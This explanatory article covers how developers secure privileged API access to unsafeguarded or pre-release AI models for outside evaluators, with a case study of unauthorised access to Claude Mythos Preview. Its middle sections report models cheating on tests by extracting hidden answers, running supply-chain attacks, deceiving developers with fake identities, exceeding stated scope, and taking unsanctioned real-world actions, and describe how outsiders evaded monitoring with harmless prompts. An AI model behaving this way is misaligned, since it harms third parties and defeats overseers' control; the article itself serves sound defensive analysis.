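# Access security for privileged AI model APIs during external testing

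## What privileged model access is and why outside testers receive it

Companies that train large AI models usually keep them on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Before releasing a new model, several of these developers also let outside organisations test it. These external evaluators often use versions or settings that ordinary customers cannot, such as an unfinished model or the finished model with its safety filters switched off. Privileged access is permission to query such a version or setting. Access security means limiting this access to the people the developer gave it to.

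The public and restricted versions of a model may differ very little. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put Claude Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software infrastructure. In the system card, the report published alongside a model, Anthropic describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse. Safeguards are measures to keep users from getting harmful output, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. On chemical and biological risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic therefore keeps Fable customers from using Mythos through a setting on its servers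 and an entitlement, the record of which models and settings an account may use.

### How a key ties a request to an account

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of agreed requests that one program can send to another. To use a model through an API, a customer's program sends text to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns the output. The weights stay on the server. Each request also includes a credential, most often an API key, which is a secret string that the developer issues to an account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the key is sent in the request header, and usage counts towards a particular organisation and project. The server can look up the account's entitlement and answer or reject the request accordingly.

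This exchange doesn't establish who sent the request. OpenAI's API accepts keys as "bearer" credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token, for internet software generally, as one that any party in possession of it can use to reach the resources it covers, without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key. The server therefore treats anyone who holds the API key as the account holder. Under a stricter scheme, the caller would also have to sign something with a private key that never leaves its own machine, so a person who had copied only the token could not use it.

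According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, a key identifies the project that makes a call but not the person behind it, and a stolen key has no expiry, so a thief can use it until the owner revokes or regenerates it. Some keys can be set to expire, and OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends doing so. The lack of individual identification is harder to fix. If ten people in a testing team use one key, the developer's logs show one caller. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that sharing a key, even among trusted colleagues, makes usage harder to track.

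### What each form of access lets an evaluator measure

The simplest privilege is early access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. An evaluator who can query a checkpoint before release may find a dangerous capability while the developer can still act on it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give two further reasons why testing the commercial product is a poor substitute. Its guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and its rate limits may leave the evaluator with too few samples for a statistically sound result. They also note that early access has a weakness, because the model may change between the test and the release.

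Refusals are the main reason to give testers more than early access. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models on biology, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. One of its tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, asks about practical laboratory work on especially dangerous viruses. The later checkpoint refused 0.1% of the samples and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused over 90% of the same test, but SecureBio found that it scored higher than the later checkpoint on the questions it answered. Marking refusals as wrong answers would have put Opus 4 below 10% and suggested that it knew almost nothing about the subject. Its score on the questions it answered is also unreliable, since those questions may be easier than the ones it refused.

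A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. It removes most of this difficulty because it attempts the whole test. Developers use such models themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a check on its own dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade each one for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Outside evaluators who receive only the final model have no comparable baseline. Those who receive both versions can also compare them to estimate how much of the protection comes from the refusal training.

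Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's own trained refusals in place, because classifiers are separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model. In SecureBio's tests with the content filter off, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint still refused, wholly or partly, in 23% of the samples of one agent task, and it announced a refusal in every run of another. After some of these refusals, the model proposed a safer alternative and then supplied material that met many of the criteria for the original request. Counting refusal statements alone would have overestimated the protection in these runs. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts as well as count the refusals, and it helps to know whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

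Raw chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often hide it from customers. Evaluators can use it to tell whether a poor answer reflects a limit of ability or a decision to hold back, and Charnock and colleagues add that it can expose dangerous patterns of reasoning that the final answer leaves out. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, received API access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, meaning that the model would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.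 Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither number a robust measurement. Cheating also leaves traces in a model's actions, so the raw reasoning helps evaluators catch it but is seldom the only evidence.

Log-probabilities serve precision. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The logarithm of the probability of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

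log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Without log-probabilities, an evaluator has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average, there is about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that a thousand samples will contain none, so a careful evaluator could well miss it. With an interface that reports log-probabilities for competing tokens, one query can give the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. The gain is smaller for free text, because the same dangerous content can be worded in countless ways. Log-probabilities can also expose details of the model's size and architecture to an evaluator who analyses them, as Charnock and colleagues report from earlier research.

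Custom fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. It can draw out behaviour that no prompt elicits, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a determined user could get the model to do. It matters most for models that customers can also fine-tune. The evaluator's data sets, and any ways around the safeguards discovered in the process, also become sensitive material.

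### The access levels of Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues sort these forms of access by how much of the model they expose. Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on custom data and a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some of the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). White-box access exposes all the activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights in training) and lets the evaluator choose the fine-tuning objective. The paper then defines three access levels that combine model access with the information and time an evaluator needs. In its reading, each level corresponds to one of the standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

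| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Substantial, such as the methods behind internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
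| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations, gradients and logits (raw token scores), custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers | Comprehensive, such as data-set contents and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They present the mapping to the code as their interpretation. They based the levels on public information about current practice, and the code leaves room for disagreement over what is appropriate. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant increases in capability, and AL3 where a deployment decision depends on the result or where privacy-preserving tools can protect the model's internals. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

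The access levels describe how thorough a test can be, so a developer who wants to know how much harm a lost key could do needs a second scale. Helpful-only models and disabled classifiers sit at AL1, the lowest level, because an evaluator can use them without seeing any internals. The paper credits black-box access with "strong security guarantees", but those guarantees cover the developer's intellectual property and weights, not misuse. Its own example of a malicious evaluator is one who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Someone who obtained log-probabilities for a well-guarded public model would learn something about its design, which mainly interests a competitor, whereas someone who obtained a helpful-only version could use the model's full abilities.

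### METR's categories of data and credentials

METR (2026) published something closer to that scale in August, in an account of two security incidents it had suffered earlier in the year. It divides the material it handles into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

1. Published data, such as transcripts and results that METR has already released.
2. Generic model access. The data are unpublished results and transcripts from public models, and the credentials are API keys for public models.
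3. Sensitive model access. The data are results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden chain of thought. The credentials are API keys that open hidden chain of thought, non-public models, or models without production safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents at a developer.

The line between categories 2 and 3 matters most for API keys. Two keys that look alike and go to the same server can fall into different categories because they grant different access. In a footnote, METR puts an otherwise public model with zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, in category 2. It puts a model with disabled safeguards, or one to which a government has restricted access, in category 3. METR calls the scheme simplified and mentions finer gradations,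 such as models that require checks on the customer's identity.

A release date (category 4) ranks above a key to a model without safeguards (category 3). That order makes sense for an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but someone worried about harm to the public might well reverse it. The order may make little difference in practice, since METR keeps both categories behind information barriers.

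### Who receives privileged access, and on what terms

Government institutes are among the main recipients. OpenAI and other companies let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and third-party evaluators test models before deployment, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the two institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with classifier scores and documented vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Non-profits such as SecureBio and METR receive similarly deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. The report also draws on an embedded exercise, in which outsiders work inside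 the developer.

Other recipients get access for commercial reasons. Developers hire security firms to attack their safeguards, and they contract with data suppliers whose workers write and grade training examples, often on unreleased models and in systems the supplier runs. Early-access partners are customers who get a model before everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 before opening it to subscribers, and during the preview of GPT-5.6 it had worked with "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" to test its defences. An early-access partner may hold privileged access without doing any testing, so more people can reach a restricted model than evaluate it.

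*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that third parties have good reason to doubt companies that evaluate themselves, and that public information rarely shows under what conditions a developer ran a test or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Much of the missing detail is legitimately confidential, so the paper proposes giving independent experts deep but secure access. It reports that developers who currently grant such access use custom contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

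The publicly known terms of access vary considerably. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The four companies in the risk report had no right of approval over the published document, but any of them could have silently withdrawn before it appeared. Access also depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern inside the British government, according to the Financial Times's sources.

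### Sharing and theft

Privileged access can reach people outside this circle in two ways. In unauthorised sharing, someone who legitimately holds the access passes it on, perhaps by lending a login to a colleague outside the project or giving a friend the key. In credential compromise, an outsider obtains a key, token or login without its owner's consent. This does not require a break-in. OpenAI describes committing a key to source code as a common route, since anyone who can read the code can then copy the key. A bearer key proves only possession, so the server cannot tell from the key alone whether the evaluator, a friend or a thief is using it.

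Evaluators defend against leaks and breaches in different ways. In a February post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) distinguishes confidentiality measures, which mainly address leaks by its own people and also reduce the risk from insiders, from security measures, which guard against breaches and limit the damage an insider could do. Some precautions serve both purposes. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can query it or see its outputs, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename. Other researchers therefore have nothing to share, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts gains no access to the model. A stronger login check stops the thief but does little about an authorised researcher who decides to let someone else in.

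## What a leaked key gives the person who holds it

Someone who obtains a key to a public model with ordinary settings can use, at the account owner's expense, a service that anyone can buy. The developer's safeguards still apply. A privileged key can be much more dangerous, because the developer has removed some of those safeguards for the evaluator's work. The danger depends on which safeguards are missing and how long the key keeps working.

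### The safeguards that a privileged key skips

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 to stop members of the public from getting help with biological weapons. A classifier screens the prompt. If the prompt gets through, the model's training should lead it to refuse. If the model answers anyway, a second classifier can block the output. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. Slower programs later review the traffic. They are more accurate because they have more time, but they can't stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic can use their findings to ban the account and to retrain the classifiers against the technique that worked, which it aimed to do within days to weeks.

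An outsider needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, to get past the layers that act in real time. Anthropic's testing showed that experts need significant effort to find a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across harmful requests, and that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable. Someone with a privileged key may avoid both the effort and the loss of capability.

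Which layers are missing depends on the arrangement. An account with a classifier exemption still faces the model's refusals, which were frequent in some of SecureBio's tests with the content filter off. A helpful-only model has no refusal training, but classifiers can still block its output if the developer leaves them on. If an evaluator has a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, neither safeguard blocks the answer, and the remaining ones, monitoring and the ban, act only after it arrives.

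Anthropic's 2025 report also describes the controls that should make up for a missing classifier. The company grants exemptions only to organisations with which it has an established relationship, after checking that they are legitimate, take basic security measures and have complied with its usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. Its policy requires such alternative controls to provide "equivalent levels of assurance". This arrangement is reasonable while the vetted organisation is the one using the account. If the key leaks, whoever holds it gets the exemption without having passed the checks that justified it.

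Monitoring is also weaker on an evaluator's account than on an ordinary one. Under zero data retention, programs that review traffic afterward have nothing stored to check. After a theft, the developer may know how many tokens the thief used but not what the thief asked for. Classifiers can still screen live traffic, but an evaluator may well have asked the developer to turn them off. Some developers refuse zero data retention for their strongest models. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers have to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5.

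Even with full logs, an evaluator's history of alarming prompts makes a thief hard to spot. A monitor might flag one request in 10,000 from an ordinary business and half of the requests from a thief interested in weapons. A thief's request is then 5,000 times as likely to be flagged as one of the business's own, so a single flag is strong evidence that something is wrong. But an evaluator running a biology test might also trigger the monitor on half of its requests, in which case a flag doesn't help the developer tell the evaluator from a thief. An automatic ban would lock out the evaluator on the first day of testing. The developer has to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual volume of requests.

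### A leaked key compared with stolen weights

A leaked privileged key and a stolen copy of the weights can both give an unauthorized person access to a model without safeguards, but they differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| | Leaked API key | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | Yes, as soon as the developer or the account owner notices | No |
| Metered | Yes, by rate limits and prices | No, the thief's hardware sets the only limit |
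| Logged | Usually, but without content under zero data retention | No |
| Tied to the developer's servers | Yes, so the developer can restore safeguards or withdraw the model | No, the thief can run and retrain the model anywhere |
| Able to be copied onward | Yes, in a single message, but all copies share one account's limits and stop working together | Yes, as a very large file, and each copy works independently |

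The key is clearly the smaller loss on four of the five points, but the comparison is less clear for copying. A model's weights take up so much storage that Anthropic can hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. It hopes eventually to set the limit so low that a thief could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. This kind of limit can't stop someone from copying a key, because a key fits in a line of text. Anthropic also requires an employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. A plain bearer key has none of these protections unless the developer adds them.

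Revoking a leaked key stops further queries but doesn't remove what the holder has already learned. That includes the model's answers and possibly some knowledge of where the safeguards are weak, which Charnock and colleagues warn could help adversaries. Someone who used a stolen key to find a jailbreak could keep using that jailbreak against the public model after losing the key.

The distinction between public and restricted versions matters little if the weights are stolen. A thief who takes only the weights leaves the classifiers behind, and Anthropic's policy says that fine-tuning would probably make the remaining safeguards easy to remove. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says that a determined and highly sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of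 reaching the unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. A privileged key gives people with far fewer resources temporary access to such capabilities.

### How much use a leaked key allows

The amount that a thief can extract has an upper bound. Let *r* be the rate limit in tokens per minute, *t* the minutes until someone revokes the key, *B* the money left under the account's spending cap, and *p* the price per token. Then:

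tokens used ≤ min(*r* × *t*, *B* ÷ *p*)

In this invented example, an evaluator's account allows 200,000 tokens per minute at $20 per million tokens, with $5,000 left under the cap. The evaluator discovers the theft after three days, or 4,320 minutes. The rate limit would allow 864 million tokens in that time (200,000 × 4,320), but the cap stops usage at 250 million ($5,000 ÷ $20 per million). A thief working at full speed reaches the cap in just under 21 hours, so discovering the theft on the second day instead of the third would save nothing. Revoking the key after two hours would limit usage to 24 million tokens, worth $480.

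Without the cap, the three-day theft would cost $17,280. Evaluators often need a higher rate limit than ordinary customers, and a limit ten times as high would raise the uncapped loss to $172,800. One of METR's incidents in 2026 cost about $600,000, so a loss of this size is realistic. With the cap, the loss stays at $5,000, although the thief reaches it in about two hours at the higher rate limit. The formula holds only if the server enforces the cap immediately. If billing data arrive late, the thief can exceed it.

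The cap does much less to prevent harm. Suppose a dangerous answer takes 5,000 tokens, including the question. At the example price it costs 10 cents, and the $5,000 cap leaves room for 50,000 such answers. Cutting the cap to $500 reduces the financial loss by 90% and still leaves room for 5,000. If each attempt has a probability *q* of producing what the thief wants, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

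P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, 5,000 attempts make success practically certain. Reducing the chance to roughly 40% would require lowering the cap to about $5, or 50 attempts, and an evaluator could test almost nothing with that budget.

Anthropic said in 2025 that most of the ways a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk involve help with long processes over many interactions, and that its new protections were not meant to stop people extracting commonly available single facts. But prolonged help also costs little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to language models during eight weeks of laboratory work. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $28 in the example. A thief who needs that kind of help would need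 the stolen key to go unnoticed for weeks, so revocation matters more than the cap in that case.

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with hardened defences and no deliberate way in, and let OpenAI's models attack it with their safeguards disabled. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A $5,000 spending cap on a leaked key would pay for 29 runs at the median cost. Revoking the key within five hours would have interrupted every successful run.

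AISI's result probably overstates how easily a thief could do the same to a real company. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI on the remaining barriers to a real attack, which include the safeguards and monitoring on frontier models, the need to gain initial access, and the need to avoid or outpace defenders. A leaked key to the configuration that AISI tested would remove the safeguards but not the other barriers.

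### What tests of models without safeguards have found

AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. It published the result in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still carried out some complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

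The model made these attacks by departing from its task, so the percentages do not measure how much it would help an attacker. They compare three different models, so they cannot show how many attacks the classifiers would have prevented in any one of them. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The finding still matters for leaked keys, because a thief who runs such a model as an agent may cause damage without intending to.

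The same has happened to a careful evaluator on the real internet. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. OpenAI says AISI turned the classifiers off to measure the model's underlying capability and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Two actions are too few to conclude that the missing classifiers were to blame. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a thief might be unable or unwilling to do the same.

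How much a leaked key adds also depends on what the thief could download instead. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The safety measures of the two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were largely ineffective, and repeating a request was enough to get past DeepSeek's occasional refusals, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who needs only the capabilities of the older closed models therefore has little reason to steal a key. For anyone else, a few months' lead can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every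 run it completed.

For chemical and biological weapons, the strongest evidence of added danger comes from the tests behind Anthropic's June 2026 warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

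The strongest sign that the model might cross that line came from an exercise on a defensive problem. Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with someone skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, and the time saved is only an estimate because no pair worked without the model. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the designs would work.

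Anthropic also tested a harmful scenario, mostly with a helpful-only snapshot of the model. Five teams of three people reported moderate to high help with most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every team's plan. The model invented citations and data, and it seldom recovered well when someone pointed out its errors. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that it helped most when the user already had expertise, so a leaked key would help a trained chemist more than a beginner.

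Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

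This result offers some reassurance about what a novice could have done with a leaked key in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests because so few people in either group finished. The trial was designed for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The uncertainty range is wide, from a modest disadvantage (0.74 times) to a large benefit (2.62 times).

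The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Its participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, or may guide a beginner through practical steps that are hard to convey in a written answer. The participants were also inexperienced at getting help from a model, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their novices and Anthropic's PhD biologists differed in training, the models they used and whether they had to get experiments to work in a laboratory, so the two sets of findings do not contradict each other. No published trial has yet given novices in a laboratory a 2026 model without safeguards.

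## Sharing by people who were given access

People who were given access often share it for convenience. An evaluation team with one API key needs it on each researcher's computer and in the programs that run tests overnight. Someone copies the key, and later copies it again for a new colleague. The key may still work after that colleague has moved to another project or employer, and by then the team may not know how many copies exist.

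Subcontracting extends access to people the developer has never met. The developer signs an agreement with a supplier, the supplier hires workers or brings in a second firm, and each party checks only the one it hires. Even a few vendors can employ many workers. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors in developing its models.

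Other people share access on purpose. A tester may lend a friend a login as a favour, or to show off a model that the public can't use. Some testers make their access public in protest at how the developer has treated them. Secrecy can also make a model more attractive to outsiders. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck compared Anthropic's marketing of its restricted Mythos model to a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to break into a system.

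The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access during a project, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one person shares is then about 5% for 50 people and about 86% for 2,000. These numbers are invented, and real people don't act independently, since colleagues pick up each other's habits, but the risk still grows with the number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, as saying that the leak "was bound to happen." Lindner thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the companies that Anthropic had admitted.

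### Why the server cannot tell a colleague from a stranger

A bearer key is the same whoever sends it, so the server has to rely on indirect signs, such as the network address and time of each request, to detect sharing. These signs work poorly for evaluators, who often work from home, travel, and run tests on rented cloud machines whose addresses change. Their automated tests also normally send many requests at once and at all hours.

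If contractors work through a vendor's system, that system may forward all their requests under a single account. The developer's server then records which vendor sent a request, but only the vendor's login records show which worker made it. If a worker lends their login to a friend, those records attribute the friend's requests to the worker.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It restored access gradually after negotiations. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, but vetting an organisation doesn't give the server a list of its staff. Similarly, a developer that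 learns an outsider is using a team's key has to cut off both the outsider and the team unless it can tell their requests apart.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release because the model was skilled at attacking software. In testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools.

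On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The members met in a private Discord channel, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE. The group therefore got access through Anthropic's suppliers, and none of the reports attributes the access to the thousands of employees at Glasswing companies whom Lindner had in mind.

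The group also had to find the model, so it guessed the online location from the way Anthropic had named the locations of earlier models. It knew about this naming partly from data stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI systems and that had been breached through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. The guess was one of several strategies the group tried, according to *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026).

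Members of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they reached the model. The evidence about what they did with it is weaker because it comes from the group's side. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group used Mythos Preview regularly but not for cybersecurity. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that its uses included "building simple websites". CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, had reportedly not received access. The group described its motive as curiosity. But Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* and SiliconANGLE both report that it kept to harmless prompts at least partly to avoid detection. Someone with worse intentions would have had the same reason to start with harmless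 prompts.

Avoiding cyber prompts would also have defeated the monitoring that a developer is most likely to use for such a model. A program that searches for attempted cyberattacks would have no reason to flag a request for a simple website. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. That wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the access from journalists.

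Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or extended beyond the vendor environment. This is reassuring about its network, its other customers' data and the model's weights, but people could use Mythos Preview from inside the vendor environment. Anthropic had restricted the release to keep the model's abilities away from people it hadn't vetted, and several such people had access to it for at least two weeks.

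The Discord group's success shows that the route existed, but it is no evidence that anyone else used it. Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A well-funded intelligence service could certainly recruit or deceive a contractor's employee, but this group got in because one of its members already worked for the right firm and another company's stolen files helped it find the model.

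### Stolen credentials or misused ones

The published accounts disagree about how the group came to use the contractor's access, although most draw on the same Bloomberg report. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* uses the most neutral wording. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds a detail about shared accounts. Only PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI security products, describes an outright theft.

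| Account | How the group got in | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Sabah | By several means, including the access one member had as a contractor's worker | Misuse by the holder |
| Tom's Hardware | A contractor's worker used their own access to reach the model, then opened it to others | Misuse by the holder, followed by unauthorised sharing |
| SiliconANGLE | Through the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor | Probably unauthorised sharing |
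| Hackread | By exploiting shared accounts and API keys of vendors that do penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) | Loose sharing inside a vendor, with or without theft |
| PointGuard AI | With a contractor's credentials that someone had compromised and taken | Credential compromise |

The theft version has the least support. PointGuard AI gives no evidence for it beyond the reporting the others also use. Bloomberg's source was employed by a contractor to Anthropic, as Davies notes, and SiliconANGLE describes the owner of the credentials as a member of the forum. Someone whose login had been stolen would be unlikely to belong to the group using it. Hackread's version and the misuse versions could both be true, since the worker might have used an account that several of the vendor's staff shared. In that case, the login records might not show whose access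 it was.

Stronger login checks work against thieves but not against an authorized user who shares access with friends. A developer that treated the incident as theft could spend heavily on login security and still be exposed to another contractor sharing access.

The guess about the location suggests a failure that none of these labels quite covers. If the worker had needed Mythos Preview for their job, the vendor would presumably have told them where to find it. The worker may instead have had permission to use other Anthropic models and found that the same access also opened this one. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry had no inside knowledge of the incident, so his description is only as reliable as the reports behind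 it. If he is right, the entitlement control failed, because the system recognised a valid account but did not properly check whether that account could use that model.

Predictable names made the failure easier to find, and Underhill recommends locations that outsiders can't guess. This would have slowed the group down, but the entitlement check would still have been necessary, because a worker who learned the location could share it as easily as a password.

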